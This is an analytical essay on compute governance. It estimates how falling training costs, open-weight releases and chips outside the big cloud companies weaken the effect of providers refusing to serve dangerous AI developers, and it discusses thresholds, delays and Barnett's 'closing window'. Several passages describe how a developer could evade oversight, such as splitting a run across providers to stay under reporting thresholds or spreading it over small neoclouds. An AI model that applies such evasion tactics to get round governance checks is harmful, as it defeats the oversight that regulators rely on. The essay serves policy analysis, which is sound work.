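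### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months. In 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at about four months overall, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put it at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which is at the upper end of that range.

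The lag is a poor measure of the compute needed to catch up. If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of 1.8 in four months, and at 60-fold a year, by a factor of less than four. A company that matches a closed model after four months may therefore have used a quarter to a half as much compute as the closed model took, unless its methods were better to begin with or it learned from the closed model's outputs. Catching up this quickly usually takes a well-funded company with thousands of chips.

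Once that company publishes the model, which may happen in less than a year, a small developer can download it. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, that developer would have to wait over two and a half years to train the same model with a hundredth of the chips. Downloading would become a slower route if companies stopped publishing their best models, but the compute needed to train a model from scratch would keep falling.

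## Whether cheaper models weaken pressure on providers

If dangerous models keep getting cheaper to train, a refusal by the large providers should achieve less every year. The argument has four steps:

1. A refusal stops a developer only if the developer needs more compute than it can get elsewhere.
2. The compute needed for a given dangerous capability falls over time.
3. Outside capacity does not shrink as fast.
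4. So for any given capability, refusal eventually stops working.

The second step is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. They expect it to make regulating the creation of such models "increasingly challenging". Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

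The conclusion follows only if "working" means stopping the developer outright, as it does in the first step. Also, "eventually" could mean next year or the 2040s, and a government would want to know which.

### How outside capacity compares with what a project needs

At the end of 2025, owners other than the five largest cloud companies held 29% of the world's approximately 20 million H100e, or about 5.8 million. The table divides that 5.8 million by the number of H100s that various projects would need for 100 days. The last column instead uses 2 million, the number left if providers with 90% of the world's AI chips refuse. These ratios are illustrative, not published estimates.

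| Project | H100s for 100 days | Outside chips per chip needed if the five refuse | If providers with 90% of chips refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 40 | 14 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 200 | 70 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 2,000 | 700 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 1% of its pretraining compute | 7 | 830,000 | 290,000 |

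Winning over the owners of another 19% of the world's AI compute would take an enormous diplomatic effort, and it would still leave a developer planning a 10²⁵ FLOP run with 700 times the outside capacity it needed.

The chip counts are rough. Heim and colleagues estimate that a 10²⁶ run takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, about twice the table's figure. Using their estimate would cut the ratio for that run from 200 to about 100.

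The ratio also changes quickly. If the world's stock of chips triples every year and the five companies keep their 71%, outside capacity triples too. If the requirement also falls by a factor of three to six over the year, the ratio rises by a factor of 9 (3 × 3) to 18 (3 × 6).

The assumption that total computing power triples each year may now be slightly too high. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate, because older chips will make up less and less of it. The latest growth figure, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is already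 close to this, at 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the ratio rises about 8- to 16-fold a year.

A government could try to offset this by persuading more providers to refuse. If the ratio would otherwise rise ninefold each year, the refusing group would have to increase its share from 71% to about 97% within one year, and to 99.6% within two, to keep the ratio constant.

### What a stranger could rent

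Most of the 5.8 million H100e are already booked, reserved for their owners' use, or possibly unavailable to foreign developers. Smaller neoclouds and other minor owners hold about 2.4 million. If 1% of those were free, which is a guess, a newcomer could choose from 24,000. That is eight times what a 10²⁵ FLOP training run needs, compared with about 2,000 times for the full 5.8 million, and only a sixth of what the largest known run needs.

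Even these 24,000 would be scattered among many owners. A neocloud with 50,000 H100e, large for one of the fifteen companies that follow CoreWeave, would have 500 free, enough for a 10²⁴ run in 100 days but not for a 10²⁵ run. However, developers can spread a training run over many small sites at some extra cost.

Another option is to train part of a model with one provider and then move it to the next. Heim and colleagues discuss this as a way to evade a reporting threshold, because no single provider would supply enough compute to have to report the customer. They suggest that providers also measure how fast a customer uses compute. A customer who rents 60,000 H100s for two weeks would then stand out, even if it leaves long before the training run is finished, but a customer who rents 500 would not.

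These corrections reduce the ratio greatly, but the ratio grows enough to cancel them within a few years. The largest known run needs 290 times as many chips as the example neocloud has free. The next table shows how long this gap takes to close if the neocloud's free capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, in line with the world's stock.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Yearly rise in the ratio | Years until the neocloud can fill the order |
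|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6× | 5.9 |
| 2.1× | 5.5× | 3.3 |
| 3× | 7.8× | 2.8 |
| 6× | 16× | 2.1 |
| 60× | 156× | 1.1 |

At the middle rates, a capability that first appears in a model as costly as Grok 4 comes within reach of an ordinary small provider's customers after two to three years. It would take about a year less if 10% of the neocloud's chips were available instead of 1%, and it would also happen sooner if a large outside supplier such as SpaceX took on the customer.

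### Delay and added cost

A refusal that doesn't stop a developer may still slow it down, and a delay of a few weeks can matter. Pilz and colleagues mention that Amazon's cloud business banned Parler, a far-right social network, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Parler was back online with another host within weeks.

Falling requirements limit how long such a delay can last. Suppose a developer needs 2,900 H100s for 100 days but can find only 500. If it starts immediately, it will finish in 580 days. If it waits a year and the requirement falls threefold, it will need only about 970 for 100 days, and the same supplier may by then have 1,300 free. With those, the run would take about 75 days, and the developer would finish about 140 days sooner than if it hadn't waited. The refusal would therefore delay the developer by about eleven months. That might be long enough for investigators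 to find it. But open-weight models usually catch up with closed ones in less time than that, so the developer may be able to download an equally good model while it waits.

A surcharge also adds less in dollars as runs need less computing power. A 50% surcharge on a $21 million run is $10.5 million. If the computing power required falls threefold each year, the same run costs about $2.3 million after two years at the same hourly price, and the surcharge is under $1.2 million.

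Cheaper models make threats to punish providers more effective in one respect. A developer with a given project brings the provider less profit, so a smaller expected penalty is enough to make the provider refuse. Small providers might therefore readily turn away suspicious customers, provided they recognised them. But the chance of punishment probably falls as well, because the government is less likely to notice an order for fifty chips than one for five thousand.

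### If efficiency gains depend on scale

The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that new methods help mainly in very large training runs. If so, the compute needed for a dangerous capability may fall more slowly once it is low, which would weaken the second step of the argument.

The objection mainly lengthens the time the example neocloud would need to catch up. In the second table, their rate of 2.1-fold a year gives 3.3 years instead of two to three. Even if methods stopped improving, the neocloud would catch up after about six years because it would own more and better chips.

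From the study of 36 past improvements, Barnett concludes that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow the search for better methods, and that governments would probably need to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions. To enforce a ban on research, a government could in principle keep track of the people who can advance the leading models, since the group is still fairly small, and interview them regularly, as Barnett suggests in the later paper. But they could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and AI systems that do the research themselves would make such tracking far less useful.

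Governments would also have little time to react, because developers can use a better training method in their very next run, and a more efficient way of running a model cuts costs immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes this point and adds that automated research could speed up these improvements.

### Concentration and the number of chips outside

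AI computing capacity outside the five companies more than doubled in 2025, so their rising share of the world total is weaker evidence against the third step than it looks. Barnett similarly argues that even if governments can easily track most of the world's chips, the number left untracked may be large enough for a dangerous training run.

Barnett proposes that governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from large cloud companies instead, which would keep more chips where governments can monitor them. In the extreme case, if the five companies bought every new chip from now on, outside capacity would stay at 5.8 million H100e, minus any chips that wear out. The requirement would keep falling, however. The ratio would still rise three- to sixfold a year, instead of 9- to 18-fold, so even this policy would only slow the loss of leverage.

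Leading developers might squeeze out other customers. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. This would certainly make renting harder in the meantime. But after five years the total would be 243 times as large, so the 20% left for everyone else would be about sixty times what they use today.

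Five more years of tripling are not guaranteed. Epoch AI notes that annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion, about 3% of the US economy, and that growth at this pace can't continue for long without a dramatic change in the wider economy. If the stock stopped growing while the leading developers kept taking a larger share, outside capacity would shrink. But the third step would fail only if that capacity fell to a third or less of its size each year.

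### New dangers and the largest models

The argument is about a given capability, but governments may care more about whichever capability is newest and most dangerous. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models that cost the most to train, because these tend to be the most capable. By the time a small developer can reproduce one dangerous capability, the leading developers may have discovered another that still takes a hundred thousand chips.

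Leverage over the largest projects may even be growing. The compute used in the largest training runs has risen about four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, although data on closed models since early 2025 are limited. If these runs keep growing fourfold a year and outside capacity grows threefold, the ratio of outside capacity to the largest run falls from 40 to 30 after one year and to 17 after three. A refusal would then become more effective at stopping a new record-size training run, even as reproducing the previous record model gets easier to do with outside capacity.

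This supports Heim and colleagues' choice to limit oversight to customers who can develop or run the most advanced systems, which they made partly to spare small companies and individuals the burden. The four-step argument doesn't show that their scheme would fail to achieve its purpose.

AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, is one exception to the pattern. Pilz and colleagues note that it took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. One H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed could do that in about three days. Similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon. Providers could not stop a developer who needed so little compute by refusing service, even in the year the capability was discovered.

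The answer also depends on whether a capability remains dangerous after the leaders have moved on to better models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that some harms become largely possible once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as reliably automating a phishing campaign. For these capabilities, restricting a rival's compute doesn't preserve a gap in the long run, because developers on small fixed budgets eventually cross the threshold too. The objection about new dangers is stronger in fields such as cybersecurity, where better models also help defenders.

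### Running many copies

Small developers may be able to train or download a dangerous model long before they can run it on a large scale. A group that wants thousands of copies working for weeks may need hundreds of chips, even if one copy fits on two. Pilz and colleagues argue that control over large amounts of compute would let governments respond quickly to harm from large-scale use, whatever the model cost to train. Owners of large data centres could also run far more copies for defence than an attacker could run.

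This is a good reason to expect leverage to last for a project that needs a million copies, but a weaker one for a project that needs ten thousand, because the developer can divide those among dozens of small providers. The earlier example took 628 older accelerators, and if 24,000 H100e were available outside the large companies, the developer would need only a few per cent of them.

The number of chips needed for a given amount of work is also falling quickly. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Li's study, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.2 to 5.1. The calculation assumes that each copy of an agent has already read 262,000 tokens and then handles about 1,000 new ones. On this kind of work, one Nvidia GB300 chip can do as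 much as eight H200s.

If a job needs 800 H200s, a developer with access to newer chips could do it with about 100. Real performance may differ, and in a test with the open-weight model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the calculated throughput. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, with a gain of about 2.2-fold from the next generation of chips.

Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the GB300, provided about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents in mid-2026 but only 50% of the world's peak computing speed. Google's own chips make up a smaller share of agent capacity than of peak speed. Many neoclouds buy Blackwell chips, so companies outside the largest five may well hold more than 29% of the capacity for running agents, though no source seems to have calculated their share.

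Providers could try to recognise a capable model by how much compute its owner uses to run it. Ansari warns that this method would become outdated in the same way as limits on training. As efficiency improves, an equally capable model uses less compute, so a detector set for today's models will miss later ones.

### When someone publishes the model

An open-weight release immediately cuts the compute a developer needs by as much as several years of better training methods would. Before DeepSeek published V4-Pro, training a similar model would have taken about 2,800 H100s for 100 days. Afterwards, a developer could adapt V4-Pro with at most about 28 H100s over the same period, if fine-tuning takes 1% of the pretraining compute.

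Governments can't reverse the release of an open-weight model. According to Barnett, the parameters of the largest ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Barnett calls verifying that a model has been deleted an unsolved problem, even when the model has never left its developer. Training leaves many copies on many chips, and someone may steal or hide one before inspectors arrive.

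If open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones, a small developer will usually be able to download a model with a given capability well before it could afford to train one. The earlier estimate of two to three years is therefore closer to an upper limit, and applies only if nobody publishes or leaks a comparable model first.

Pressing the publisher of an open-weight model may be more useful than pressing the provider. A company that trains a leading open-weight model needs thousands of chips and is publicly known, so it is much easier to find than the people who later download the model. However, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI are all Chinese, and Western governments have limited influence over them. American cloud companies might slow these developers' work by refusing to rent them chips, but the developers could still use chips they already own or rent from Chinese providers.

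### Using the time before capabilities spread

Pilz and colleagues accept that leverage is temporary and want governments to use it while it lasts. They describe a "critical period" between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to people who would misuse it. They say oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". During that time, governments could require developers to test their models and report the results, so that governments learn about dangerous capabilities before they spread.

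Governments could then prepare defences that don't depend on compute. If a model can help design a pathogen, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests, and governments can control the sale of laboratory equipment. These measures would still work after the model became available to everyone. Pilz and colleagues say that where defence is not possible, governments may have to restrict the spread of a capability in advance. They also note that the critical period could get shorter if the leading developers slowed down for safety, because the others would be less far behind.

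*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. It compares developers that always spend $1,000 on training with leaders whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year in the default scenario. In the long run, the cheap models come close to the best ones in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The paper calls the period before then a "governance window", in which regulation can concentrate on a few large companies. It also warns that the window lets small groups accumulate power.

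The result depends on how much a small difference in loss matters. Capabilities can appear suddenly, so two models with nearly the same loss might differ in what they can do. The cheap models may therefore take longer to become dangerous than we would expect from their loss.

### Revising thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds in their current form will probably fail to reduce risk. If she is right, a provider that refuses only customers above a certain size will turn away some harmless projects and accept some dangerous ones, even if methods stop improving.

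Supporters of thresholds mostly accept that the numbers will need revising. Heim and colleagues want regulators to re-evaluate the thresholds constantly and to look at other signs of risk, such as the training data or how many people use a model. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulators give new models a broad set of tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. Regulators would leave a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

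Such a rule could keep a threshold tied to the same capability, but the number would soon become very small. Starting from the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, threefold annual improvement would reduce it to about 4 × 10²³ after three years, or about 110 H100s running for 100 days. Sixfold annual improvement would reduce it to about 5 × 10²², or 13 H100s for the same period. Providers would then have to screen large numbers of small customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must either monitor more and more of the world's compute or monitor a large amount from the start.

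### Barnett's closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether major governments could still restrain AI development if they came to believe it was unacceptably dangerous. The paper's plan goes well beyond pressure on cloud companies. It builds on the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed, which would ban large training runs and monitor data centres, and it also restricts research that would undermine the ban.

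Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make this plan unworkable and judges how hard each would be to reverse. Continued progress in algorithms is in the worst category, "almost impossible", along with the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The spread of untracked chips is only "difficult" to reverse. A refusal by other countries to allow inspections is reversible, since governments can change their minds. Some developments make others worse. For example, each improvement in algorithms does more damage when there are more untracked chips, because more people can use it.

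The paper gives no date for the window to close, and Barnett says there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. Governments might learn only afterwards that they had passed a critical point. Barnett therefore recommends acting early by tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing ways to monitor what chips are doing.

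This is a reasonable response if the worst outcome is catastrophic and the early measures are cheap, as Barnett believes. But the classification of the fifteen developments is a judgement, and the paper doesn't estimate the cost of the measures. Barnett also says the measures are less useful to governments that would settle for much less certainty and safety. That may include a government that only wants to make life harder for a hidden developer, since a refusal that delays the developer by eleven months could be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop them.
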